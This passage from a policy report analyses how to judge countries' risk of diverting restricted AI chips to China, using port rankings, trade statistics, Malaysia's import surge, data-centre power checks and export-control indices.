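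Rankings also change for commercial reasons unrelated to a country's customs service. Memphis fell from third to sixth among cargo airports after it lost a contract with the US Postal Service. The Lloyd's List analysis finds that a port's traffic increasingly depends on how the big shipping lines arrange their networks, and less on its country's economy.

Transshipment also makes total volume harder to interpret. A port counts a container twice if it unloads it from one ship and loads it onto another, so transshipment hubs look busier than ports that mostly serve local factories and shops. Global Maritime Hub's *Transhipment hubs drive growth in global port volumes in 2025* names these hubs as a major source of last year's growth. The distinction matters for diversion because transshipped cargo often never clears local customs. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export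 Control Compliance* treats transshipment as a separate stage from getting goods out of the first port. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, lists transshipment in Southeast Asia among the routes by which restricted chips still reach China. A port's transshipment share would therefore be more informative than its rank by total volume.

### Measures closer to the route

Direct cargo flights to mainland China and Hong Kong would be a more relevant measure than a country's total cargo, which includes everything it sends to Rotterdam or Los Angeles. Malaysia has no airport in the cargo top 20, but a photograph in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ airport world’s 19th-busiest cargo hub* (2025) shows a Shenzhen Airlines freighter loading for Kuala Lumpur. The count has to include flights to Hong Kong, which has the busiest cargo airport in the world, and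 should include passenger flights, since airliners carry freight under the cabin.

Air-freight tonnage on the same routes would be an even better measure than flight schedules, because it shows how much other cargo a crate of servers would travel with, not just that a link exists. Neither measure shows what the cargo is, and both miss goods that change planes in another country.

For sea freight, the United Nations' trade body publishes a Liner Shipping Connectivity Index, which combines measures including the number of ship calls, ship capacity and the number of regular services. Shanghai has the highest score, according to DNV's *New global report ranks top container ports worldwide*. A version of the index for pairs of countries would suit a rating better, because it can show how well Vietnam or Sri Lanka is connected to China. The shipping data should carry less weight than the flight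 data, though, because AI chips are mostly suited to air freight.

Indexes of port performance are less useful. The World Bank's Container Port Performance Index tracks how quickly ports process ships. *China’s ports are by far the most efficient in the world* (Yang, 2026) reports that seven of its top ten ports are Chinese, counting Hong Kong. *Only One U.S. Port Makes Global Top 50* (LaRocco, 2026) reports that Philadelphia is the only American port in the index's top 50 for 2025. Philadelphia is not among the five American ports in Diario del Puerto's top 50 by volume. How quickly a port processes ships also doesn't show how closely customs officers inspect the cargo.

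Broader logistics indexes can be misleading if a high score is treated as a sign of diversion risk, because good port governance can raise a country's score. DNV ranks Singapore first partly for its transparent governance, and countries score higher on the World Bank's Logistics Performance Index if customs clearance is efficient and shipments can be tracked. Anyone using these indexes to rate diversion risk should take only the parts on infrastructure and connections, and assess customs quality separately.

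Free-trade zones are areas where companies can store, repackage and resell foreign goods without paying import duty, usually with fewer customs formalities. Port and airport rankings don't account for these zones, even though they are convenient places for goods to change owners before moving on. The best-known example is Jafza, next to Jebel Ali in Dubai, with more than 11,000 companies and over $190 billion in trade, according to Voronoi. Like the rankings, those figures measure capacity. It would be more useful to record whether customs officers can inspect goods inside a zone, whether companies must report what leaves it and where it goes, and whether the country's export control law applies there.

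## Reading trade data for signs of diversion

Trade statistics come closer than port rankings to showing what companies moved. Grunewald and Aird used them in 2023 to judge how well a shipment would blend in with a country's electronics exports to China. Journalists and analysts have since used them mostly to look for sudden changes that might mean diversion is already under way.

Trade large enough to hide a diverted shipment from customs officers also hides it from analysts. The 50 diverted shipments that C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth about $13.4 million over three years. That is 0.2 per cent of the value of the computer equipment that Taiwan reportedly sent to Malaysia alone in four months of 2025. In the countries with the most trade to hide shipments in, figures that show nothing unusual are therefore almost no evidence against diversion, and a rating should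 not rate a country as lower risk because of them.

### The codes that cover AI chips

Customs officers classify goods with codes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification of traded goods. Nearly all countries share the first six digits, four for a broad heading and two for a subheading, and many add further digits of their own. Heading 8471 covers computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, Nvidia classifies its AI servers under 8471.50, for processing units, and its AI accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, for computer parts.

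Neither 8471.50 nor 8473.30 is specific to AI. The first also covers ordinary web servers and many desktop computers, and the second also covers memory modules and computer cases. Unmounted chips fall under heading 8542 with other integrated circuits. None of these codes distinguishes a B200 from an H200, or either from a chip that needs no licence.

Six-digit data would at least separate laptops from servers, because laptops have their own subheading. But the public figures from Taiwan's trade agency that Tom's Hardware used stop at four digits, so they mix cheap notebooks with servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The choice of codes can also change the result a great deal. Tom's Hardware puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $1.87 billion, up 366 per cent in a year. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025)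 gives $2.40 billion for the same month from the same agency, up 1,390 per cent. Most of the difference in growth comes from the year-earlier figures, which were $402 million and $161 million respectively. The two outlets probably counted different codes, though neither explains the discrepancy. A rating that awards points for growth could therefore score Malaysia very differently depending on which figures it used.

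Where trade records include weight, value per kilogram can help distinguish AI servers from other computers. An eight-chip AI server is worth roughly $1,800 per kilogram, based on the figures in the section on cargo airports, while a $600 laptop weighing 1.5 kilograms is worth $400 per kilogram. If the average value per kilogram under heading 8471 rises steeply, AI servers are probably making up more of the trade. Value per kilogram can't be used to distinguish approved servers from restricted ones.

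### What trade statistics leave out

A country's trade statistics generally leave out goods that only pass through it on their way elsewhere. If the server in the earlier example had been diverted at Seoul, the United States would have recorded an export to the Philippines with no matching Philippine import.

Analysts look for gaps in mirror data, which are the exporting and importing countries' separate reports of the same trade flow. The two reports almost never agree, even when everyone is honest. Exporters usually leave out international freight and insurance, while importers usually include them. Goods that leave by sea in March may arrive in April. Customs officers in the two countries may assign different codes to the same goods, and some countries leave goods in free-trade zones out of their import figures until the goods enter the local market.

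Countries also identify trading partners differently, which matters a lot for AI chips. An exporting country usually records the last known destination, while an importing country usually records where the goods were made. Suppose an American company imports a server made in Taiwan and sells it to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. The United States would record an export to Malaysia, but Malaysia would probably record an import from Taiwan. Malaysia's mirror comparisons with the United States and Taiwan would then each be off by the price of the server, even though nobody did anything improper.

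The size of a gap is therefore weak evidence of diversion by itself. An analyst can learn more by checking whether the gap widened after a new export control, and whether the gap for similar goods that nobody needs to smuggle, such as printers, stayed the same.

### Malaysia's import surge

Malaysia is the best-known case of a sudden jump in imports. TrendForce reports that it imported a record $2.74 billion of graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) from Taiwan in April 2025. Imports for the first four months totaled $6.45 billion, against $4.877 billion in all of 2024, so the monthly average had roughly quadrupled. TrendForce took the numbers from a news site, which had taken them from a post on X that cited Taiwanese government data. Customs codes don't identify GPUs, so calling these imports GPUs is an interpretation, and the totals may include other computer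 equipment.

Malaysia's own statistics confirm the surge. In April 2025, imports of all goods from Taiwan were up 101.7 per cent from a year earlier and imports of capital goods, such as machinery and computers, were up 114.1 per cent, according to Trading Economics' *Malaysia Imports Hit All-Time High*. Imports from the United States also more than doubled.

The case for diversion rests mainly on timing. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia soared in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its chip controls, from only $3.4 million in March 2023. But the tighter controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power abroad, and press accounts describe them as the main customers of Malaysia's cloud data centres. Servers bought for those customers would produce the same jump at the same time, and renting them out was generally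 legal, so the jump could be a response to the controls without being a violation of them.

Malaysia's central bank governor attributed the imports mainly to building and upgrading data centres, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia invests in data centres to boost exports* (2025). MATRADE, the country's trade promotion agency, gave a similar explanation when imports of capital goods, including servers, rose 56.8 per cent in November 2025. Officials would naturally prefer this explanation, but it is also what one would expect in Malaysia, where most data-centre equipment comes from abroad, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026), a report from AMRO, a regional economic monitoring body.

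Some of the equipment was probably going to factories that assemble server racks. According to *Malaysia’s AI Chip Curbs Shake Server Supply Chains*, a TrendForce article on Malaysia's export permits for AI chips, the Taiwanese company Wiwynn has assembled racks in Johor since 2023, and at the end of 2024 Supermicro began shipping from its own new capacity there, which can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If each rack held just one $200,000 AI server, a full month's output would contain $1 billion worth of servers.

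A factory's supplies can look like finished servers in trade statistics. Nvidia uses the code for complete systems, 8471.50, for its HGX products too, which are multi-chip assemblies that server makers build into their own machines. Taiwan sent Malaysia only $61 million of computer parts in March 2025, a small fraction of the trade in complete systems, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

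Buyers also had a reason to import chips early. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including Malaysia, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule only days before it was due to take effect on May 15. A rush to beat the deadline may explain why imports peaked in April, but it can't explain the growth over the whole year, because early buying would have been followed by a slump. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia rose 89.6 per cent in 2025, according to ING's *Taiwan's trade surplus nearly doubled in 2025 amid AI-driven demand*, and Malaysia's imports of capital goods were still growing by more than 50 per cent a year in October and November.

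Taiwan's exports to countries other than Malaysia also grew quickly in 2025, rising 78 per cent to the United States and 178 per cent to Mexico, which assembles servers for the American market. Exports of information, communication and audio-video products to all countries rose 89.5 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan. Total exports to Malaysia grew at almost exactly the same rate, although the comparison is rough because it sets one category of goods against all goods. Much of the apparently unusual growth in exports to Malaysia was part of a worldwide boom in AI servers.

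Malaysia's import figures for 2026 are uneven. Imports from Taiwan fell 13.6 per cent in the year to January (Trading Economics, *Malaysia Import Growth at 7-Month High*), then rose 36.4 per cent in the year to February (Coloma, 2026, *Malaysia Trade Surplus at 3-Month Low*). *Malaysia Imports Rise Less than Expected* (Husna, 2026) reports that in May, imports of capital goods were down 18.3 per cent but those of electrical and electronic products were up 23 per cent. It also reports a 134.9 per cent fall in another import category, which is impossible, so its breakdown needs checking against the official tables.

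Malaysia's exports rose 27.5 per cent in the first half of 2026, while its imports rose 16.9 per cent, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2026). By September exports were up 54.5 per cent in a year, and DIGITIMES's *AI需求帶動大馬出口創新高 9月年增54.5%* (2026) attributes this to demand for AI products. Higher output from server factories would produce this pattern, but so would a growing reexport trade. Reexports made up 26.4 per cent of exports in October 2025 and had grown by 36.4 per cent in a year, against 9.7 per cent for goods made in Malaysia, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics*. But the reexport figures cover all goods and all destinations, and they include only what exporters declared.

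Growth thresholds also go out of date quickly. According to *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026), Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026. Data-processing machines made up 33.5 per cent of that, or about $24 billion a month. Malaysia's record month of April 2025 would equal only a ninth of that monthly average. A screen for unusual trade should use a country's share of world server imports as well as the value of those imports.

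### Could Malaysia's data centres have used the servers?

An analyst can check whether new data centres explain a country's server imports by estimating how much power the servers would need and comparing it with the data-centre capacity the country added. The estimate is the value of the imports divided by the price of a server, multiplied by the power each server draws.

Prices vary with the chip. In two alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, H100s cost about $25,000 each at the server makers' prices. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, which works out to at most about $34,000 per GPU. Many of these GPUs seem to have been newer Blackwell chips. An eight-chip H100 server uses at most 10.2 kilowatts (kW) and an eight-chip B200 server at most 14.3 kW, according to Nvidia's specifications. The table applies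 these figures to the $6.45 billion that Malaysia imported from January to April 2025.

| | If all were H100 servers | If all were Blackwell servers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $25,000 | $34,000 |
| Price per eight-chip server | $200,000 | $272,000 |
| Number of servers | 32,250 | 23,700 |
| Maximum power per server | 10.2 kW | 14.3 kW |
| Total power | 329 MW | 339 MW |

As a rule of thumb, every billion dollars of AI servers needs about 50 MW, before cooling. This figure hardly depends on the type of server, because newer machines both cost more and draw more power.

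It depends much more on how one measures the capacity that Malaysia added:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Grid connections completed for data centres, January–September 2025 | 1,900 MW |
| Data-centre capacity, 2024 to end of 2025 | 355–495 MW |
| Power that data centres drew, March–September 2025 | 225 MW |
| Power that data centres drew, March 2025–March 2026 | 569 MW |

The figure for grid connections comes from Bernama's *UTILITIES SECTOR SET TO BENEFIT FROM MALAYSIA’S DATA CENTRE EXPANSION* (2026). By this measure Malaysia had ample room for the servers, but a connection shows only how much power a site may eventually use. AMRO puts data-centre capacity at 505 MW in 2024 and between 860 and 1,000 MW at the end of 2025, so four months of imports would have taken up between two-thirds and nearly all of a year's new capacity. If imports had continued at the same pace all year, the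 servers would have needed about 1,000 MW, or two to three times what Malaysia added. A large share must then have been stored in warehouses, left the country in locally assembled racks or gone somewhere else.

The power that data centres draw is harder to inflate than a developer's announcement. It was 485 MW in March 2025 and 1,054 MW a year later, according to Focus Malaysia's *Western data centre shift fuels Malaysia’s utility demand*. Bernama reported 503 MW in June and 710 MW in September. These totals include cooling, so the estimate for the servers must too. If cooling and other overheads add 30 per cent, the imports would draw up to about 440 MW at full power, but demand had risen by only half that much by September.

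This looks suspicious, but it has ordinary explanations. Companies can take months to install servers, and servers seldom run at full power. Demand did rise by 569 MW by the following March, though some of that increase came from servers that arrived after April 2025 and from equipment unrelated to AI. The import figure is also inexact. It includes laptops and servers that factories later sent abroad, which makes the estimated need for power too high, and it omits servers from the United States and elsewhere, which makes the estimate too low.

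The result is compatible with Malaysia having used everything it imported, but also with substantial diversion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs at the company's sites, which leaves some 50,000 unaccounted for. If all of them had left Malaysia, they would have reduced power demand there by 64 to 89 MW, which is less than the 140 MW width of AMRO's range for capacity at the end of 2025. The national check is therefore too coarse to detect even one of the world's largest alleged chip smuggling cases.

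Comparing server purchases with data center capacity works better for a single company, because an investigator can establish its purchases, floor space and power contract with some precision. For a country rating, the comparison mainly helps catch extreme cases, such as a country that imports $2 billion of servers but adds only 10 MW of data center capacity.

### Singapore's bills

Singapore seemed to be an extreme case in early 2025. Nvidia had attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to the city in the three months to October 2024, and a city of six million people could not plausibly use that much of Nvidia's output. *Singapore buys only small amount of Nvidia chips, official says* (Gao and Heijmans, 2025) reports that American officials were looking into whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips there.

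Singapore's Second Minister for Trade and Industry told parliament that the 22 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly revenue attributed to Singapore reflected where customers were billed (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025). Large international companies often handle purchasing for many countries from one office. Products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter and went mostly to large companies and the government.

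In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters, and it restated earlier years on the same basis. The billing figures below come from Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* and the headquarters figures from Nvidia's annual report. Both cover fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025.

| | By billing location ($bn) | By customer's headquarters ($bn) |
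|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| All others | 7.9 | 4.4 |

When revenue is counted by headquarters, Singapore falls under "all others", which total only $4.4 billion. At least $19 billion of the revenue billed in Singapore must therefore have come from companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China, which supports the minister's account. He did not mention that revenue from China is about $8 billion higher by headquarters than by billing location. Chinese companies must therefore have been billed at least that much outside China and Hong Kong. Such purchases can be legal, and could have included ordinary graphics cards or chips made to comply with the controls, such as the H20. But a rating based only on where goods went would miss them.

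The minister's answer also does not show where the other 21 per cent went. It removes the main reason for thinking that chips pass through Singapore in large numbers, but a company there can still order chips for delivery to Malaysia and arrange their diversion without any of them entering Singapore. Singapore's role as a billing centre therefore still matters to an investigator looking for hidden buyers, though one deciding where to inspect warehouses can largely ignore it.

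The new figures are even less useful for rating third countries. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $63.8 billion from American customers, $12.0 billion from Taiwanese customers, $4.6 billion from Chinese customers and $1.3 billion from everyone else. Revenue from chips that reach Johor, Malaysia, through a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwanese, so companies there could buy billions of dollars' worth without changing the $1.3 billion figure.

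### Screens from the White House report

The White House's August 2026 report on illegal transshipment contains the most developed official methods for finding rerouted goods in trade data. It concerns Chinese products that reach the United States through third countries to avoid tariffs, which is nearly the reverse of the problem with chips.

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, looked for products at the six-digit level that met four conditions: the United States put a tariff on the Chinese product in 2018, China's share of US imports of it then fell, China's share of a third country's imports rose, and that country's share of US imports rose as well. The council's upper limit on the value of the rerouted goods was the smaller of China's exports to the third country and that country's exports to the United States. Its more cautious method counted only the rise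 in the third country's share since the tariffs. The results for 2025 ranged from $34.2 billion to $89.6 billion.

The Commerce Department used records of individual shipments to flag goods when the same eight-digit product entered a local area from China and left that area for the United States in the same quarter. By this test, about $67 billion of goods passed through Mexico, India and Vietnam in 2025. The test matches products and places but doesn't trace individual goods, though the White House calls it strict. If one factory in Monterrey imported Chinese motors and its neighbour exported Mexican-made motors to the United States under the same code that quarter, the test would flag the Mexican motors.

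The report also collects five estimates of the total, including one each from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the supply-chain analysis firms Exiger and Altana.

| Estimate | $bn a year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 40 | Rerouting alone, from a statistical model of trade in 2023 |
| CEA | 60 | Rounded midpoint of the council's range |
| Exiger | 75 | Midpoint between $51.1 billion of suspicious shipments and an upper limit of about $100 billion |
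| Commerce Department | 109 | Fall in imports from China of 459 types of product that other countries supplied instead |
| Altana | 303 | Goods that moved through a chain of facilities, possibly including genuine processing |

The White House says these figures are not directly comparable but also presents them as converging, even though they differ by a factor of more than seven. The Commerce Department's $109 billion includes every case in which an American company switched to a real factory in another country, so it doesn't measure transshipment. The estimates still disagree under stricter definitions, because the department's estimate from matching shipments is higher for three countries than the council's midpoint for all of them.

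Countries' shares of US imports add up to 100 per cent, so when China's share falls, the combined share of all other countries must rise. The report emphasizes that the share from more than 40 suspect countries rose as China's fell, and considers this unlikely to be chance. But those countries include Canada, Mexico, Japan and the whole European Union, so their combined share had to rise. Anyone who plots chip exports to China against exports to "other Asian countries" can make the same mistake.

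For chips, the goods start in Taiwan or the United States and end in China, so the council's tests would read as follows:

| Tariff evasion into the United States | Chip diversion to China |
|---|---|
| The United States taxes the product if it comes from China | The United States restricts exports of the product to China |
| China's share of US imports falls | Direct shipments from Taiwan and the United States to China fall |
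| China's share of the third country's imports rises | The third country's imports from Taiwan and the United States rise |
| The third country's share of US imports rises | The third country's share of China's imports rises |

The Commerce Department's match would flag a local area that imports servers from Taiwan or the United States and exports servers under the same code to mainland China or Hong Kong in the same quarter.

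The screens are easy to reverse in principle, but the last step is much harder to observe. A company evading tariffs normally still declares its goods to US customs and lies only about their origin, so the shipment appears in the import statistics. A smuggler moving chips out of Malaysia has a strong reason to misstate the destination or the contents. The exports then look like something else or don't appear at all, so the fourth test would fail in the cases that matter most.

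Chinese import records might fill part of the gap. American controls don't make it illegal to sell the chips in China, so an importer there has had less reason to deceive Chinese customs than the exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs. If China reports more servers arriving from a country than that country reports sending, the discrepancy merits investigation, subject to the usual cautions about mirror data. The method has become less dependable since China began restricting some Nvidia chips itself. Licensed H200s are also recorded under the same codes as smuggled B200s.

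Short time limits also miss slower resales. Exiger treats goods that leave within 90 days as more likely to have just passed through, and the Commerce Department looks within a single quarter. Neither rule would have caught the Manila company in the earlier example, which kept its server for a year before selling it to Shenzhen. A longer window would catch more such resales but also produce more false positives, especially in Johor, where server factories and data centres are close together.

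All these screens need a way to separate rerouting from ordinary growth. The sanctions on Russia after February 2022 provide one, because Western governments banned some exports and not others. An analyst can compare how exports of banned and permitted goods to a nearby country such as Kyrgyzstan changed afterwards. Kyrgyzstan was probably just buying more if both grew at the same rate, but rerouting to Russia is the more likely explanation if the banned goods grew much faster.

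AI chips have no such convenient comparison group, because the most similar unrestricted products, slower processors and ordinary servers, share their HS codes. Laptops have a separate code, but the AI boom has increased trade in servers far more than trade in laptops, even in countries with no smuggling. Comparing countries would work better. Australia is also building large data centres and is an unlikely route to China, so its server imports per megawatt of new capacity would give a rough idea of what legitimate data centres need. If Malaysia or Thailand imported two or three times as much per megawatt, and exports from local server factories didn't account for the difference, investigators would have good reason to ask where the extra servers had gone.

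## Judging a government's export controls and cooperation

If a country imports far more servers than its data centres could use, the next question is what its government does about the surplus. A reexport that breaks US law may be legal locally, and even where it is illegal, customs officers may not look for it. American officials have long given more weight to a government's conduct than to a country's ports and airports.

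### Official tests in 2007 and 2010

In February 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered creating a new class of countries, "Destinations of Diversion Concern", to which exporters would probably have faced stricter licensing. *Country Group C* (2007), an advance notice seeking comments before a proposed rule, listed five criteria: the volume of transit and transshipment, inadequate controls on exports and reexports, a demonstrated inability to control diversion, a government unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods, and a government not directly involved in the diversion. BIS presumably included the last criterion because it meant the group for governments that fail to stop diversion and had harsher measures in mind for those that take part in it.

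Only the first criterion concerns logistics. Grunewald and Aird, who ranked cargo volume first for shipping, wanted to predict where smugglers would go. BIS wanted to push governments to act, and no government will shrink its port in response to US pressure.

The notice drew nine comments in two weeks, mostly from American companies and trade associations but also one from the Dubai Chamber of Commerce (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Record of Comments*, 2007). BIS never turned the notice into a rule, so it never designated a country. *A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) argues that the draft alone was enough to get the countries it targeted to create control systems. Those countries were hubs that the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network had used.

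The UAE fits this account fairly well. Export Law Blog quotes a 2007 press report in which a senior Commerce Department official said the new group would not include the UAE. The country's cabinet had just approved a draft export control law, and its economy minister had held talks in Washington. But the press report also described the decision as a sign of close cooperation between the two governments, so the threat may not be the whole explanation.

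Congress used similar tests in a 2010 law on Iran. *Destinations of Diversion Concern* (22 U.S.C. 8543) requires the president to designate any country whose government allows substantial diversion of certain sensitive goods to Iran. Three of its four criteria closely follow those of 2007. The other replaces the volume of transit with the volume of goods diverted to Iran, so a busy port no longer counts against a country. This test is fairer but much harder to apply, because diverted goods rarely appear as such in trade statistics.

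Under the U.S. Code, the president must require licences for the goods concerned within 45 days of reporting a designation to Congress. The president can delay the requirement for 12 months at a time if the foreign government is improving its controls, and can also waive it. The designation ends when the president certifies that the controls are adequate.

No president appears to have used this power. Iran Watch's *Maximum Pressure on Iranian Arms Production* still presents it as an available tool, in a passage about China. The law lets the president classify the report to Congress, but a designation could stay secret only if the president had delayed or waived its main consequence, a licence requirement, because exporters would have to know about it.

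### The UAE's promotion

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missiles, to A:5, a group of favoured partners. Its earlier classification had made a close security partner look like a serious diversion risk, according to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026).

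BIS's reasons for upgrading the UAE's status were partly diplomatic. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* lists the UAE's position as a major defence partner, its support for US security interests and its commitment to implementing export controls. Only the last bears directly on diversion. According to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, BIS also suggested that having its own officer in the country and cooperating with local authorities reduce the risk of diversion.

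Grunewald and Aird named the UAE among their ten likely routes in 2023. Their rating doesn't contradict the BIS rating, because they mainly assessed what smugglers could do there, while BIS assessed how far it trusts the government. But anyone who uses official country groups to measure the quality of export controls is also measuring how much Washington values each country as an ally.

### Scoring a control system

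The most ambitious attempt to score export controls directly comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that specialises in nuclear proliferation. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024), in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024*, rank 200 countries and territories on 104 indicators. A high score means strong controls, so a risk rating has to turn it upside down. The maximum is 1,300 points, which the index's weights divide as follows:

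| Component | Maximum points | World average |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the financing of weapons programmes | 400 | 30% |
| Enforcement | 400 | 42% |
| Legislation | 200 | 63% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 200 | 54% |
| International commitments, such as treaties | 100 | 58% |

Nine of the indicators subtract points, and two rounds of expert judgement can raise or lower a score. Total scores ranged from minus 188 to 1,083, with France first and Singapore fifth.

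The researchers work mainly from public sources, including reports that governments file with a United Nations committee. They check these against the text of national laws where they can, and they interviewed experts with direct knowledge of more than 60 countries. They didn't visit the countries or send out questionnaires, and they had to drop some promising indicators, such as how well intelligence agencies detect smuggling networks, because the data are secret. Relying on public sources favours what governments publish over what they do, although the heavy weight on enforcement partly corrects for this.

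The index is of limited use for AI chips because its information dates from 2022 and 2023, before Malaysia introduced its permit rule, and its indicators mainly concern nuclear trade. A country can have an excellent list of controlled centrifuge parts but no rule on AI chips. Someone rating countries for AI chips would do better to use the scores for enforcement, legislation and monitoring, which make up 800 of the 1,300 points. The score for weapons treaties has little bearing on chips. The financing score should get at most a small weight, though the bank checks behind it might also expose a shell company.

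### What happened with Russia

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made a rough test of the index possible. In *A Strategic Challenge*, Albright and colleagues looked up the 2021/22 scores of 31 countries that had played some part in supplying Russia. BIS had named 17 of them as common transshipment points for restricted goods. The institute added three more transshipment countries, seven whose dual-use goods had turned up in Russian military programmes, and four that had sent Russia arms.

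On average, the 31 countries scored above the world average in all five components, and so did the 17 on the BIS list. Singapore, which was on that list, scored 963 points. Estonia, Finland and Latvia, the three countries the institute added, scored between 955 and 991.

Countries with a lot of high-technology trade have more reason to build export controls and also more goods to divert, while the world average includes small islands with few controls and few such goods. The comparison with that average is therefore not evidence that strong controls attract smugglers. The analysis shows that a high score does not rule out diversion, but it can't show whether a high score makes diversion less likely, because it doesn't compare the 17 countries with similar trading countries that Russia did not use.

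The component scores are more informative than the totals. As a group, the 17 countries did relatively well on legislation, but seven of them, including China, India and Turkey, earned less than half the points for enforcement. Kyrgyzstan had a respectable total of 687, but it belongs to a customs union with Russia, and goods cross between them with few checks. The customs union mattered more for Russian procurement than most of the index's indicators.

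Albright and colleagues nevertheless suggest using the total score as a first indication of risk for countries they didn't study. On their own evidence, the score would be a poor way to clear a country, since a supplier who treated 950 points as safe would have cleared Singapore and three of Russia's neighbours.

### Corruption as a stand-in for rule of law

Grunewald and Aird used substitutes instead of scoring export controls. The first was Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks 180 countries by how corrupt their public sectors seem. They used it as a rough measure of the rule of law, reasoning that a government with weak rule of law is less likely to investigate shell companies or enforce export law. The table shows their figures next to the later Peddling Peril ranks and includes two of their measures of alignment with China.

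| Country | Corruption rank, 2022 | Peddling Peril rank, 2023/24 | Net view of China in poll | Vote on Uyghur debate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Taiwan | 25 | below 50 | – | – |
| United Arab Emirates | 27 | 36 | +24 | against |
| Malaysia | 61 | 40 | +5 | abstained |
| Vietnam | 77 | below 50 | −30 | – |
| India | 85 | below 50 | −35 | abstained |
| Kazakhstan | 101 | 43 | – | against |
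| Thailand | 101 | below 50 | +34 | – |
| Indonesia | 110 | below 50 | +28 | against |
| Philippines | 116 | 48 | −8 | – |
| Mexico | 126 | 38 | +29 | abstained |
| Pakistan | 140 | below 50 | +69 | against |

Singapore has the fifth-cleanest public sector in the world by this measure, but Grunewald and Aird still rated it a likely route. They do not think the link between corruption and smuggling is strong, because smugglers of other goods are known to operate in Singapore and Taiwan. They thought the link was even weaker for shipping chips than for buying them. Smugglers who use honest-looking paperwork don't need to bribe anyone, and a reputation for clean government may even make their paperwork more convincing.

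Corruption is also a poor guide to export controls. Mexico ranks 101 places below Taiwan on corruption but above it in the Peddling Peril Index. This may partly reflect a fault in the index, since Taiwan is not a UN member and cannot join many of the treaties that earn points. Grunewald and Aird quote a 2017 assessment that describes Taiwan's export control system as strong and modern, but its isolation as making it a target for illicit trade. But Malaysia, Kazakhstan and the Philippines also do much better on export controls than on corruption. Where a country has a direct export control score, there is little reason to use its corruption rank instead, except perhaps for land crossings where border guards take bribes.

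### Alignment with China

The second substitute was geopolitical alignment, on the theory that a government friendly to Beijing will be slower to stop goods from reaching China. To measure it, Grunewald and Aird combined a Morning Consult opinion poll, a 2022 vote in the UN Human Rights Council on whether to debate China's treatment of the Uyghurs, debts to China, official visits, and membership in alliances and in China's Belt and Road Initiative.

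These measures often give conflicting results. The UAE voted with China and belongs to the Belt and Road, yet BIS has just promoted it. The Philippines also belongs to the Belt and Road but has a defence treaty with the United States. Twelve of the 16 countries in the study were Belt and Road members, so membership does little to distinguish them. The UN vote leaves out most countries because only 47 sit on the council at a time.

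Opinion polls measure the public's views, which may differ from those of the officials who run customs. Vietnamese respondents were strongly negative about China, partly because of a war in 1979 and disputes in the South China Sea, but the study still judged Vietnam feasible for both buying and shipping chips. Debt to China is also ambiguous evidence, because it gives Beijing leverage but, as Grunewald and Aird concede, can also cause resentment. Pakistan and Sri Lanka each owed China between 5 and 9 per cent of GDP.

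The theory also has a more basic problem. China may want the chips, but a third country's government has its own access to American technology to protect, and losing Nvidia as a supplier would harm the country far more than casting a friendly vote at the UN. Alignment probably matters most where a government would knowingly help China get chips, and in those cases an analyst should look for evidence of that help.

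One direct measure of cooperation is whether a government lets American inspectors in on time. Under an agreement with Washington, China had to schedule end-use checks within 60 days of a request, but Grunewald and Aird cite figures showing that it met the deadline for only 35 per cent of checks between 2005 and 2007. The same statistic for Malaysia or the UAE would be more informative than any opinion poll. BIS would have to allow for its own delays, since in 2023 its one officer in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam.

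### Is reexporting the chips illegal locally?

Malaysia has an unusually specific rule for high-performance AI chips. On July 14, 2025, its trade ministry issued a directive under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to control their export, transit and transshipment, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). Anyone who sends an American-origin chip of this kind abroad now needs a Malaysian permit, so an unlicensed reexport breaks Malaysian as well as American law. The directive also covers cargo that never clears Malaysian customs.

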